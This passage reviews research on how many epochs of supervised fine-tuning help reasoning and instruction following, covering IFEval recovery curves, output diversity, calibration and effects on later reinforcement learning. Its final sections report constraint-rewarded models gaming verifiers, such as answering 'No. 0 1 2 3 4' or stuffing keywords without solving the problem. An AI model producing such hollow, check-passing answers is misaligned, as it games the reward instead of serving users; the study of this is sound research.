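Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, provide the constraint scores that Kopiczko and colleagues lack. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base for eight epochs on 20,480 mathematics problems, with long solutions written by Qwen3-32B and checked by a program. Throughout training, they measured strict instruction-level accuracy on IFEval, removing the reasoning from each response before scoring it. None of the training data was about IFEval's constraints, so these scores measure adherence to new constraints.

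Average accuracy on IFEval over three random seeds fell from 64.2% before training to 35.6% a quarter of the way through the first epoch. It recovered to 58.2% by the end of that epoch, passed its starting point by the fourth epoch and ended at 68.4%. The standard deviation across seeds was at most 2.6 points, so the dip is real and the final gain probably is too.

Response length explains much of the dip. At the lowest point, the average IFEval response was 28,300 tokens long, near the 32,768-token limit. By the end of training, the average was 3,800, about the same as before training. Ren and colleagues describe an early checkpoint that derived an unmanageable equation for a geometry problem, wrote several times that it was stuck, and continued until it ran out of tokens. The final model made an arithmetic error on the same problem, found it by checking the result another way, and finished.

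Ren and colleagues repeated the training with other kinds of response. The next table shows IFEval accuracy for single runs of the 14B model:

| Training responses | Before | Half an epoch | 1 epoch | 2 epochs | 4 epochs | 8 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, long reasoning | 64.2% | 46.2% | 59.6% | 63.5% | 67.6% | 68.9% |
| Code, long reasoning | 64.2% | 45.7% | 65.1% | 71.7% | 75.9% | 73.7% |
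| Mathematics, reasoning removed | 64.2% | 66.8% | 65.8% | 69.1% | 69.9% | 71.7% |
| Mathematics, written by people | 64.2% | 47.5% | 47.1% | 45.0% | 49.2% | 52.8% |

The third row uses the same problems and final solutions as the first, but without the preceding reasoning. With these short responses, accuracy did not collapse. It was above its starting point within half an epoch, and the same was true of the 8B, 4B and 1.7B models. For those three, the remaining seven and a half epochs changed accuracy by less than two points. Much of the early gain seems to have come from learning to end responses, since the 14B model's average IFEval response shrank from 3,700 tokens to about 600.

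The human-written solutions were also short, but many skipped steps, and after eight epochs on them the model scored 11 points lower than it had at the start. By the end, training on the two different sets of answers to the same problems produced scores 19 points apart, a far larger difference than any between four and eight epochs.

Quality outside mathematics fell and rose with adherence, with no sign of a trade-off between them. A reward model that scored answers to open-ended requests gave the 14B model 0.53 before training, −1.94 at the bottom of the dip and 1.49 after eight epochs. The model trained on short solutions scored higher, at 2.11.

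Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the falling learning rate, which the previous section raised as a possible cause of late improvements, explains at most part of them. A complete one-epoch run, in which the learning rate decayed fully, reached only 54.3% on IFEval. A run with a constant learning rate also recovered, from about 40% after half an epoch to 67% after ten.

With further training, accuracy in that constant-rate run fell to 60.9% by epoch 16. At twice the learning rate, accuracy peaked at 63.9% after four epochs and ended at 49.5%. A 16-epoch run with normal decay finished at 65.6%, so doubling the length of training did not improve adherence even under the gentlest schedule.

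#### Repetition at a fixed number of updates

Ren and colleagues also compared repeated examples with fresh ones, using 640 updates and a batch size of 32 in both runs. One run made eight passes over about 2,500 examples, and the other made one pass over about 20,000.

| Test | 8 epochs, 2,500 examples | 1 epoch, 20,000 examples |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 61.7% | 48.0% |
| GPQA | 59.9% | 46.8% |
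| IFEval | 63.4% | 59.8% |
| Open-ended quality (reward score) | 1.10 | 0.93 |
| Detecting false statements (HaluEval) | 72.6% | 75.2% |

This comparison tests adherence, which the Baseten experiments did not, although it uses a different kind of data. Repetition scored 3.6 points higher than fresh examples on IFEval. That lead is small given how much scores varied between seeds, and it comes from a single pair of runs, so the safer conclusion is that repetition harmed adherence to new constraints no more than fresh examples did. Neither model beat the base model's score of 64.2%. The model that did had made eight passes over all 20,480 examples in batches of 256, so it processed eight times as much data as either of them in the same number of updates.

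#### Models that never recover

The recovery also depends on the model. Ren and colleagues trained 11 base models on the long mathematics solutions, and six of them ended with a lower IFEval score than they started with. Three of those losses were under two points and could be noise. The others were larger:

- Granite-4.1-8B fell from 55.2% to 42.3%.
- Qwen2.5-3B fell from 37.0% to 31.3%.
- InternLM2.5-20B fell from 51.1% to 46.9%.

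All three models had improved on a standard set of mathematics problems, Granite from 74.5% to 92.9%. Ren and colleagues call Granite a clear case of dip and recovery, but that description fits only its mathematics, not its adherence to constraints. Its IFEval score was still rising in the last two epochs, so a longer run might have closed some of the gap. A developer who tested only the model's mathematics would not have seen that it had become worse at following instructions.

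### Two epochs on half the data, and five on millions of examples

Other teams have found that repetition improves results in mathematics, but they did not measure constraint adherence. In *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models of up to 12 billion parameters on reasoning examples and tested them on seven sets of mathematics problems. In most of their experiments, two epochs on half the examples beat one epoch on all of them. Two of their three models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct, were already instruction-tuned, so the advantage isn't limited to base models.

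Kang and colleagues then trained the models further with reinforcement learning, and the benefits of repetition stopped after fewer epochs. Mistral's accuracy right after SFT kept improving up to four epochs of SFT, but its accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving after two. In one comparison using Llama, a model trained on fresh examples started reinforcement learning five points behind a model trained on repeated ones and finished almost six points ahead. The two models may have had different learning rates, so repetition might not explain the difference.

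Validation loss was a useful guide here, though a poor one elsewhere. Across the Llama models that differed in epochs and number of examples, it predicted the ranking after reinforcement learning with a correlation of 0.94, compared with 0.75 for accuracy after SFT. A rising validation loss may therefore signal worse results after another stage of training, even when it is a false alarm for developers who plan to stop after SFT.

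Several epochs can also help when examples are plentiful. In *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1*, Liu, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on up to 2.2 million solutions to mathematics and coding problems. Accuracy on both kinds of problem rose from the first epoch to the fifth and levelled off between the fifth and sixth. The plateau came at the same point for two datasets with similar prompts, although one had nearly twice as many solutions per prompt. Each extra epoch added millions of examples to the training run, so this wasn't a comparison at a fixed budget. The result still suggests that small datasets aren't the only reason reasoning models need repetition.

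Liu and colleagues also looked at an intermediate case, in which the prompt repeats but the response is new. They fitted accuracy on seven datasets to the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt, both on a logarithmic scale:

$$\text{accuracy} = a \log_2(\text{prompts}) + b \log_2(\text{responses per prompt}) + c$$

With the two logarithms on a common scale, the coefficients were 4.8 for prompts and 2.6 for responses. Adding new problems therefore helped more than adding new solutions to old ones, though the formula has three constants and was fitted to only seven data points. The paper suggests that multiple epochs help because of exposure bias, the problem that a model trains on correct text but must continue from its own imperfect text in use.

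### Why two epochs may still be enough for a short task

These results seem to contradict those of O'Neill and colleagues, whose validation losses were lowest at about two epochs and whose IFEval scores often fell after that. The training runs were similar in size. Baseten's longest run made eight passes over 5,000 examples, and one of Kopiczko and colleagues' better runs made eight passes over 6,400.

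The studies disagree less when compared on the same outcomes. Kopiczko and colleagues also saw validation loss rise with more epochs, so a developer who used it to decide when to stop would have stopped early there too and given up much of the accuracy. Baseten's models held their scores on the trained task through eight epochs. The studies do conflict on new constraints, which Baseten's models followed less and less, while Ren and colleagues' 14B model recovered and improved.

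The starting models are probably the most important difference. Baseten's untuned Qwen3-8B met every constraint in 78% of IFEval prompts. Ren and colleagues' 14B base model met 64.2% of individual constraints, a much easier standard, and reached only about 69% even after eight epochs. It had much less instruction following to lose from narrow training than a model that already follows instructions well, and almost any clean set of answers would teach it to respond and stop.

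Response length also affects how much repetition helps. Suppose a model can go off course at any token, and extra epochs cut the risk per token from 0.0002 to 0.00004. By the $(1-e)^n$ formula, the chance of staying on course rises from 37% to 82% for a 5,000-token reasoning response, but only from 97% to 99.4% for a 150-token support reply. The formula ignores a model's ability to notice and correct its errors, but it shows why reasoning models could still be improving at the eighth epoch when performance on a short task has been flat since the first.

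However, length can't fully explain Baseten's losses. Ren and colleagues' short mathematics solutions were also narrow data, and eight passes over them did not harm the model's adherence to new constraints. The two experiments also differed in their starting models and prompts. Baseten's long support prompts may have taught the model to ignore standing instructions, whereas a mathematics prompt consists mostly of the problem, which the model needs to predict the solution.

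Fresh examples also matter more when the training data is varied. Every reasoning example demonstrates the same convention of thinking, concluding and stopping, so a few hundred can teach it if the model trains on them for enough epochs. In general instruction data, one prompt may ask for a list and the next for a short summary. A small subset will miss some kinds of request, and training on it for more epochs will not add them.

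A small, carefully selected set can still give better results than a larger one on many measures. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?*, an LLM judge compared Llama 3.1 8B trained on a selected tenth of a general instruction dataset with the same model trained on all of it. The model trained on the selected tenth won more often than it lost, by a margin of 21.5% of the prompts. With a second dataset, training on all the data still gave a higher score in grade-school mathematics, 55.4% against 52.8%. The selection method favored examples that made other responses easier to predict and skipped near-duplicates, but this doesn't guarantee that the selected examples cover many kinds of constraint.

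Baseten's experiments are more relevant to a developer who wants short, constrained replies from a model that already follows instructions, and two epochs is a sensible starting point. The case for eight or more epochs is strongest for a base model that has to learn long reasoning. Even there, Granite's result is a good reason to test constraint adherence as well as mathematics.

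## Effects on diversity, confidence and later training

Nearly all the quality scores so far are averages over single responses, and a model can keep its average while its responses become more alike. Suppose two models explain several times why bread dough rises, and a judge gives every explanation 4 out of 5. One model varies its approach, sometimes starting from the yeast and sometimes from the gluten, while the other writes nearly the same three sentences each time. The first model is far more useful to a developer who wants several drafts to choose from, despite the equal scores. An average can also miss overconfidence, and it is a poor guide to how a model will respond to another stage of training.

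### Measuring variety

A common test of variety gives a model several attempts at each problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds. To estimate it, researchers generate $n$ attempts at a problem, count the $c$ that succeed, and calculate how often a random choice of $k$ attempts would include a success:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

A pass@k score is an average over problems. On a test with two problems, one model might solve each half the time, while another always solves the first and never the second. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but the first model's pass@10 is 99.9% and the second's is still 50%.

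Pass@k needs a clear definition of success. Other measures compare the responses with one another. For semantic diversity, an embedding model turns each of $K$ responses to a prompt into a vector $e$ that represents its meaning, and the score is the average cosine distance between pairs:

$$D = 1 - \frac{2}{K(K-1)} \sum_{i<j} \cos(e_i, e_j)$$

A semantic diversity score of zero means the embedding model detects no difference in meaning. Lexical diversity counts distinct sequences of one to five tokens, adjusted for length. It can be high when semantic diversity is low, because a model can express one idea in many different words.

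### Where the Olmo 3 models lose variety

The Allen Institute releases checkpoints of its Olmo 3 models from each stage of training. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, used the 7-billion-parameter checkpoints to find which stage reduces diversity most. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks. The table gives average semantic diversity as a share of the base model's. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains on pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

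| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |

Think's SFT used about 2.3 million reasoning examples generated by two other models. Instruct started from the resulting model and was trained on another 2.2 million examples from a wider range of sources. This second round of SFT raised diversity from 38% to 62% of the base level, so SFT doesn't always narrow a model's output. Karouzos and colleagues think the wider sources are the likely reason, though retraining a narrowed model may also have an effect.

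The wider sources did not help on IFEval, where Think kept 55% of the base model's diversity after SFT and Instruct only 49%.

Variety of wording was also a poor indicator of variety of content. In creative writing, lexical diversity rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while semantic diversity fell from 0.54 to 0.20. An LLM judge still preferred the final model's stories more than 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at that win rate would have no reason to suspect that the stories had become so similar.

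Some loss of diversity is welcome, because wrong answers differ from one another and a better model gives fewer of them. To separate this effect, Karouzos and colleagues also measured diversity among correct responses only. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, less than 10% of the loss remained, so nearly all of it came from the model writing fewer wrong programs. On a second programming set 38% of the loss remained, compared with 57% to 64% in mathematics and 83% on IFEval.

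By this calculation, removing failed responses accounts for only about 17% of the lost variety on IFEval. But IFEval doesn't score content, and a base model produces plenty of odd text that happens to comply with the instructions. Losing that text is an improvement, so the loss of good alternatives probably accounts for less than the remaining 83%.

The study compares training stages that differ in both data and method, so it can't isolate the effect of epochs. It does show that a model can gain in judged quality while losing most of its variety.

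### More examples and more epochs

Karouzos and colleagues used the base model as their reference, but there is no reason to think a base model has the right amount of variety. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, compared models with people instead. They fine-tuned four instruction-tuned models of two to four billion parameters on answers to three large opinion surveys. Each prompt described a demographic group and asked a multiple-choice question, and the model replied with one letter.

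Their measure is the collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match. If answer $a$ has probability $p(a)$, then

$$C = \sum_a p(a)^2$$

The collision ratio is the model's collision probability divided by that of the human respondents. A ratio of 1 means the model's answers are as varied as people's, and a ratio of 2 means two of the model's answers are twice as likely to match as two people's answers.

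Before fine-tuning, three of the four models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. With more than about 3,000 training examples, the median was within 10% of 1 for every model on every survey. Small datasets sometimes moved the ratio further from 1. On the US General Social Survey, Qwen3.5-2B started at 0.99 and rose as high as 2.22 before returning close to 1 with more data. Skobelev and colleagues repeated the experiment with Python programs, scoring how similar the programs were in structure. Two of the models began with more variety than human programmers and two with less, and fine-tuning moved all four closer to the human level.

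This is good evidence that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's output. It is not evidence for more epochs, because every run lasted three epochs and only the number of examples changed, from 8 to about 4.7 million. A simple calculation shows why the two treatments differ. Suppose 60% of a group would answer A and 40% would answer B, so two people agree with a probability of $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 0.52$. If a model exactly reproduces the answers of $m$ randomly chosen people, its expected collision probability is

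$$C + \frac{1-C}{m}$$

With 100 people this is 0.525, and with ten it is 0.57. With one person it is 1, because the model always gives that person's answer. Fresh examples increase $m$, while extra epochs leave it unchanged and bring the model closer to reproducing its existing sample exactly.

The survey data contained many people's answers to the same prompt, but an ordinary SFT dataset has one response per prompt. Each further pass therefore pushes the model towards assigning all its probability to that response. It won't get that far in a few epochs, because it also learns from the responses to similar prompts.

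Skobelev and colleagues also prove a limit on how far a model's variety can be from that of its target. If $p$ is the distribution of human answers and $q$ is the model's, then

$$|C(p) - C(q)| \le \sqrt{\text{KL}(p \,\|\, q)}$$

The KL divergence is the amount by which the model's expected loss on new human responses exceeds the lowest possible loss. Fresh data generally reduces it, and so do more epochs at first, but the guarantee weakens once validation loss starts to rise. The guarantee is also of little use for prose, because the divergence adds up over tokens. An excess of only 0.05 per token comes to 5 over a 100-token response, and at that size the guarantee is uninformative because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1.

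The result is compatible with the losses in Olmo 3, even though it trained on millions of examples, because more data moves a model towards the variety of the people or models that wrote the examples. The survey answers came from tens of thousands of people, while Think's reasoning examples came from two models. A developer who adds 10,000 more responses from one teacher model should expect the trained model's range to approach that teacher's.

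### Stable accuracy with growing overconfidence

*Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (Ruan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) looked for damage that doesn't show up in accuracy scores. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on mathematics problems with worked solutions and tested it on the grade-school problems in GSM8K. In a 20-epoch run with a low learning rate, perplexity on the reference solutions rose to 16, but accuracy stayed above 70%. A perplexity of 16 means that the model gave the reference tokens a geometric mean probability of about 6%, though a few very improbable tokens can account for most of such a figure, as in the earlier ten-token example.

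To find out what else had changed, the team compared the third and tenth epochs of a run with ten times that learning rate:

| Measure | Epoch 3 | Epoch 10 |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K accuracy | 75.6% | 76.4% |
| GSM8K accuracy with an added opening sentence | 74.1% | 72.4% |
| Average accuracy on six less similar test sets | 60.2% | 58.1% |
| Calibration error | 0.145 | 0.204 |
| Semantic diversity (out of 100) | 9.1 | 6.6 |
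| Success at identifying training examples | 58.5% | 72.2% |

Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across groups of responses with similar confidence. A response's confidence is the average probability of its tokens. By the tenth epoch, most responses had a confidence above 0.9, so confidence gave users little indication of which answers to trust. The last row shows the results of a privacy test in which an outsider uses the model's loss to tell training examples from unseen ones. Random guessing would score 50%. The increase matters to companies that fine-tune on customer records.

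The accuracy losses are modest. GSM8K has 1,319 test problems, which gives a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points, so the 1.7-point drop with added sentences is only suggestive. About half of the decline on the less similar sets comes from the science and mathematics part of MMLU, where accuracy fell from 17.9% to 12.0%. Guessing among its four options would score 25%, so both models must often have failed to give an answer in the expected form. Part of this apparent loss of reasoning may therefore be worse adherence to an unfamiliar format.

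The evidence for a loss of variety is more convincing. Ruan and colleagues repeated the comparison with Mistral and Gemma models, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. Semantic diversity fell by 28% to 51% across all six combinations of model and method. With three or more attempts per problem, the Llama model from epoch 3 solved more problems than the one from epoch 10. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose less probable tokens more often, did not close the gap.

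They recommend one to four epochs. In one of their LoRA runs, accuracy on less similar problems peaked after the first epoch and accuracy on familiar problems after the ninth, a split similar to that in *EvoLM*. The right number of epochs therefore depends on whether users will stay close to the training task.

### Near-zero training loss and better long passages

An older result seems to point the other way. In *The Hyperfitting Phenomenon*, Carlsson, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained several base models for 20 epochs on 2,000 short passages of fiction, until the training loss was close to zero. They had the models continue new texts by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. Base models often get stuck repeating themselves this way, and the extra training largely stopped the repetition.

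For passages of 256 tokens, the share of Llama 3.1 8B's continuations that human raters judged at least as good as the original author's rose from 25.6% to 42.9%. The type-token ratio, the share of tokens in a text that are distinct, rose from 34.5% to 62.6%. Perplexity on held-out text rose from 13 to 103. The models rarely copied their training passages, and blocking copied sequences made little difference to the ratings.

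The gain was smaller against ordinary sampling. With sampling, the original Llama model scored 38.5% on the long passages and about 50% on 128-token passages, where it matched the hyperfitted model. A 50-word explanation is even shorter and gives a model less room to start repeating itself, so hyperfitting would probably have little repetition to fix.

Carlsson and colleagues measured repetition within a passage and similarity between passages from different prompts. Greedy decoding gives only one response per prompt, so the finding doesn't show how much responses to the same prompt vary. A model can write a varied passage and still produce the same one every time, and they note that sampling from a hyperfitted model may be nearly deterministic.

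Hyperfitting makes a model far too sure of each token, but it can also improve the model's first choice by changing which tokens rank highest in a given context. Lowering the sampling temperature also makes a model more certain, but it leaves the ranking of tokens unchanged, so it can't alter greedy output. In *Beyond Temperature*, Li, Ding and colleagues (2026) compared hyperfitted models with lower-temperature models at the same entropy and found that temperature did not reproduce the gain in diversity. They traced most of the change in ranking to the final transformer block, the last of the model's main processing layers, which promotes some tokens that had previously ranked very low.

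### A worse starting point for reinforcement learning

Lost variety can matter more when SFT is only a first stage. In GRPO, a widely used form of reinforcement learning, the model generates a group of responses to each prompt and learns from those that score above the group's average. If every response gets the same reward, the model learns nothing from that group. With eight responses and a success probability of $p$, the chance of this is

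$$(1-p)^8 + p^8$$

If later reinforcement learning samples eight independent responses per prompt and scores each as pass or fail, the chance that all eight fail is about 19% at a success rate of 18.7% and 85% at 2%. Below a success rate of 8.3%, most groups contain only failures, so they provide no training signal for methods that compare rewards within a group.

In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, Aphale and Liu (2026) tested how the length of SFT affects this stage. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B on 5,000 programming problems, saved checkpoints at five points during training, and then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. In one set of runs, the one-epoch model peaked at a pass@10 of 0.824, while the 5.8-epoch model peaked at 0.527 and then got worse. The table gives averages over three random seeds. The last column is from a separate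 evaluation after training, with 128 samples per problem instead of 20.

| SFT epochs | Pass@1 before GRPO | Peak pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 after GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.151 | 0.806 | 0.597 |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 0.750 | 0.643 |
| 2.9 | 0.159 | 0.671 | 0.594 |
| 3.8 | 0.173 | 0.608 | 0.566 |
| 5.8 | 0.187 | 0.481 | 0.553 |

A developer who picked the checkpoint with the best pass@1 would have chosen the worst starting point for GRPO. How much worse is uncertain, because the gap between the one-epoch and 5.8-epoch models is 0.325 in the first evaluation and only 0.044 in the second. The best number of epochs also differs, at one in the first evaluation and 1.9 in the second. The 5.8-epoch model scored higher after training than at its supposed peak during training, so the two evaluations must differ in more than the number of samples.

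The effect did not appear in a larger model. Before GRPO, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B solved 35% to 41% of problems on the first attempt, well above the 8.3% threshold. GRPO improved pass@10 at all four SFT depths tested, to a narrow range of 0.841 to 0.884. The best depth was again 1.9 epochs. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that one model's accuracy after reinforcement learning stopped improving beyond two epochs of SFT.

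Aphale and Liu attribute the Qwen failure to low entropy, which fell from 0.227 to 0.120 over the five depths. The evidence for this cause is weaker than the evidence for the decline. They measured entropy before GRPO only at the first token of a response, which may not represent the rest. They also tried to restore entropy in the 5.8-epoch model with label smoothing, which trains a model to keep some probability on every token. This raised pass@1 before GRPO to 0.600 but gave the lowest peak of any run, 0.214. They conclude that a model needs entropy but that entropy alone isn't enough. More epochs also meant more updates at a constant learning rate, so longer SFT may have caused the damage, rather than repetition.

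### From code and mathematics to constrained prose

A program can check the answers to code and mathematics problems, and the wording of a solution hardly matters if the result is right. Wording matters more in prose, where it is much of what the user receives. A loss of variety that does not lower first-attempt accuracy on GSM8K could make a support assistant send hundreds of customers the same paragraph. The company may want that consistency, but the same loss would make a tool for drafting advertisements less useful.

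The closest evidence on prose is mixed. Ruan and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 10,000 general instructions and had GPT-4o judge its answers to open-ended requests. The length-adjusted win rate rose from 5.9% after one epoch to 11.6% after six, then fell to 10.8% after ten. Perplexity rose from 2.9 to 21.9 over the ten epochs. Judged quality was thus higher after ten epochs than after one, but the diversity and calibration results come from mathematics. The Olmo 3 scores on IFEval cover constrained responses but don't compare different numbers of epochs. Many epochs on a small dataset would probably also make constrained prose less diverse, but the size of the effect is unknown.

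The reinforcement learning result applies only partly to prose. The formula for wasted groups is symmetrical between success and failure, so a model that already meets a word limit 99% of the time would get identical rewards in 92% of groups. This is harmless because the model has almost nothing left to learn about the limit. The Qwen model instead came to succeed too rarely, which is a risk for prose mainly when a prompt combines several difficult constraints.

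Lost variety is a more direct problem for developers who use a verifier to reject failed responses and try again. Suppose a model keeps to a 50-word limit in 80% of its responses. If its failures are independent, three attempts will include a compliant response 99% of the time. If it writes almost the same response on every attempt, the same prompts will fail each time and the figure will stay near 80%. A model from a later epoch could therefore follow constraints more often than an earlier one on a single attempt, but satisfy fewer requests when retries are allowed.

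## What constraints cost when they are prompted or rewarded

A constraint such as a word limit could itself make answers thin, whichever model receives it. If a fine-tuned model keeps to the limit but gives thin answers, too many epochs may therefore not be the cause. Experiments that add a constraint to an existing model's prompt measure the constraint's effect on quality without further training. Reinforcement learning experiments reward adherence directly, with no example responses to copy.

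### A comma ban in the prompt

In *One Token Away from Collapse*, Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues (2026) gave seven instruction-tuned models 40 questions, such as how vaccines work or how to prepare for a job interview. They asked each question with and without an added constraint. Six of the eight constraints each banned one thing: commas, colons, semicolons, lists, the word "the", or a set of linking words such as "however". The other two banned commas together with either colons or lists. GPT-4o then compared the constrained and unconstrained answers side by side and rated each from 1 to 10 for how thoroughly it covered the topic.

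| Model | Change in thoroughness | Pairs won by the unconstrained answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | −17.4% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | −25.9% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4o mini | −31.0% | 99.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | −34.7% | 99.4% |
| OLMo 3 7B Instruct | −37.7% | 95.9% |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B Instruct | −37.9% | 99.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct | −48.1% | 99.7% |

Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5, the two models with published adherence rates, met the constraints in 93.7% and 95.6% of their responses. The main exception was the colon ban, which Llama followed only 65.8% of the time because it kept writing headings such as "Step 1:".

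Much of the loss is not needed to satisfy the constraints. A semicolon ban lowered Llama's thoroughness by 25.6%, nearly as much as the comma ban, even though plenty of thorough explanations contain no semicolons. Qwen's explanation of vaccines fell from 402 words to 55 when it had to avoid "the". More ordinary instructions had similar effects. When Qwen was told to skip openers such as "Certainly!", its answers shrank from an average of 448 words to 113, and its thoroughness fell by 40.4%. A request for a professional tone lowered thoroughness by 12.6% for Llama and 20.2% for Qwen.

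Thoroughness favors long answers, and the judge's instructions also mention structured explanation, which puts answers without lists at a disadvantage. Ten people with graduate-level education in science or engineering therefore compared 960 pairs of answers from three models, without knowing about the constraints. Helpfulness ratings fell by 17.1% for Mistral, 27.4% for Llama 3.1 8B and 43.7% for Qwen 2.5, and thoroughness ratings fell by similar amounts. Ratings for conciseness and readability fell less.

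Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues report that information scores fell 1.5 to 2.3 times as much as these surface scores. Their averages leave out correctness, the information score that fell least. Including it lowers the ratio to between 1.3 and 2.0, which still suggests a real loss of content.

The size of that loss is harder to establish. GPT-4o listed the factual claims in a sample of unconstrained answers and found only 49.8% of them in the constrained ones. But two answers from the same model rarely contain exactly the same claims, and the study did not compare unconstrained answers with each other. When Mistral could not use lists, its answers were slightly longer but still contained only 59.2% of the original claims. Ordinary variation between answers may therefore account for many of the missing claims.

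The measured loss of quality also depends on how the judge scores answers. The constraints appeared to lower the quality of Llama's answers by 3.5% when GPT-4o mini rated them one at a time, and by 23.4% when it compared them in pairs. Part of this gap may come from the scoring questions, since only the single-answer score included clarity. Still, most of the studies of epochs graded responses one at a time, so they could have missed a moderate loss of detail.

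### Whether instruction tuning is responsible

Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues blame instruction tuning, which here includes SFT and any preference training that followed it. They argue that it ties a model's knowledge to a few familiar response patterns, and that the model falls back on a brief answer when a constraint blocks one of these patterns. Their main evidence is that the base versions of three models lost much less:

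| Model | Base, without and with constraint | Instruction-tuned, without and with constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.36 → 5.88 | 8.89 → 6.59 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 5.82 → 6.23 | 8.97 → 4.66 |
| Mistral 7B | 6.01 → 5.33 | 8.28 → 6.84 |

Base models start with worse answers, so their scores have less room to fall. For Llama and Mistral, the instruction-tuned version still scored higher under the constraints than the base version did. Only Qwen's instruction-tuned version scored lower than its base, which makes Qwen the best evidence for the argument, although scores from different paired comparisons are not strictly on the same scale. The paper also doesn't report adherence rates for the base models, which is a more serious gap because a base model that ignores a comma ban will write much the same answer as it would without the ban.

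A second experiment gives better evidence that the loss is avoidable. The models first answered freely and then rewrote their answers to meet a ban on commas or on "the". Llama's answers kept 96% of their original length this way, up from 49% when it answered under the constraint from the start. The figure rose from 52% to 91% for Mistral and from 13% to 59% for Qwen. The rewriting prompt also told the models to stay thorough, which the one-step prompt did not, so separating the two steps may not explain the whole improvement. The models could evidently write long answers within the constraints, but usually did not without the rewriting prompt.

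This matters for SFT because developers often have an existing model write the training responses. If the prompt includes the constraint, those responses may already lack substance, and each epoch trains the new model to imitate them.

### Very short and very long answers

A length requirement limits content more directly than a punctuation ban. *LIFEBENCH* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested 26 models on requests for 16 to 8,192 words, or characters in Chinese. The requests set an exact length, a maximum or a minimum. Falling short of an exact length lowers the score more than exceeding it by the same proportion, so an answer 20% too short scores 37 out of 100 and one 20% too long scores 67.

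Nearly all the models handled maximum lengths well, since they can comply by stopping early. GPT-4o averaged 97.0 on maximum lengths but only 49.1 on exact lengths. On exact lengths, 23 of the 26 models scored below 60, and none scored above 40 once the target reached 4,096 words.

At these lengths, adherence and quality can fail together. Some models ended their answers early or refused to write them, which happened in more than 10% of responses on average at 8,192 words. Zhang and colleagues also found refusals in a base model and concluded that this behavior comes partly from pretraining, so instruction tuning can't be the source of every failure under a constraint.

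### Frontier models on IFBench

More recent and more capable models have the same problem. Yoon and colleagues tested frontier models on IFBench and had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rate from 1 to 10 how well each response answered the underlying request. The models that met more constraints tended to get lower quality scores. All the tested models answered the same requests well without the constraint, and those with the best adherence generally lost the most quality when it was added.

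In one example, DeepSeek V4 Pro had to include exactly five numbers in an explanation. Its answer scored 9.33 without the constraint. With the constraint, it wrote only "No. 0 1 2 3 4", which passed the verifier but scored 2.00. A full explanation with five numbers in it could also have met the constraint.

Other IFBench constraints do prevent a good answer. Pyatkin and colleagues checked samples by hand to avoid outright conflicts between a request and its constraint, but at least three of their 58 constraint types require the model to copy text instead of answering. One requires the model to repeat the request with its first word changed and not to answer it. A model that follows this constraint will get a very low quality score even though it did what the user asked.

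These constraints alone would produce some correlation between high adherence and low quality. If IFBench's 300 prompts are spread evenly over the constraint types, about 5% of them include one of the three. A model that scores 1 on these prompts and 9 on the rest would average about 0.4 points less than if it scored 9 on all of them. That is too little to explain a large drop, but it could explain some of the difference between models with similar scores.

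### Training with a reward for constraints alone

Pyatkin and colleagues used RLVR to reward constraint adherence in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model that had already been through SFT and DPO. Its score rose from 81.1 to 92.2 on IFEval, whose constraint types were in the training data, and from 25.5 to 44.6 on IFBench, whose constraints were new. Its judged answer quality on AlpacaEval 2 fell from 33.5 to 21.3, while its score on grade-school mathematics fell by only about one point.

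They also found cases where the model had stopped answering the question altogether. One prompt asked what discount would maximize a flower shop's profit and required a response of at least 972 words that included several unrelated keywords. The model filled its response with repeated keywords and never solved the problem.

Yoon and colleagues repeated this kind of training on Tülu 3 8B and on two small Qwen3 models, each with and without a reasoning mode. They used 95,373 prompts with one to five constraints each, and usually made four passes over them. On average, the share of IFBench prompts with every constraint met rose from 26.98% to 44.93%. Quality fell in all five settings, from an average of 4.51 to 2.96 out of 10.

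Some of the trained models' responses are as empty as the 11-word answer about bread dough. One model was asked to define four musical forms in a list with "!?!?" as the bullet, and it wrote the bullets and the four names with no definitions. When asked to explain a piece of code without using any word more than five times, it replied "config". The original model had already met that second constraint with a good explanation, so training made the answer worse without improving adherence.

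That pattern was common. Quality scores fell by an average of 2.05 points on prompts where a model went from failing to passing, and by 1.26 points on prompts where it passed both before and after training. The second drop is stronger evidence against the reward, because the original model had already met those constraints with better answers.

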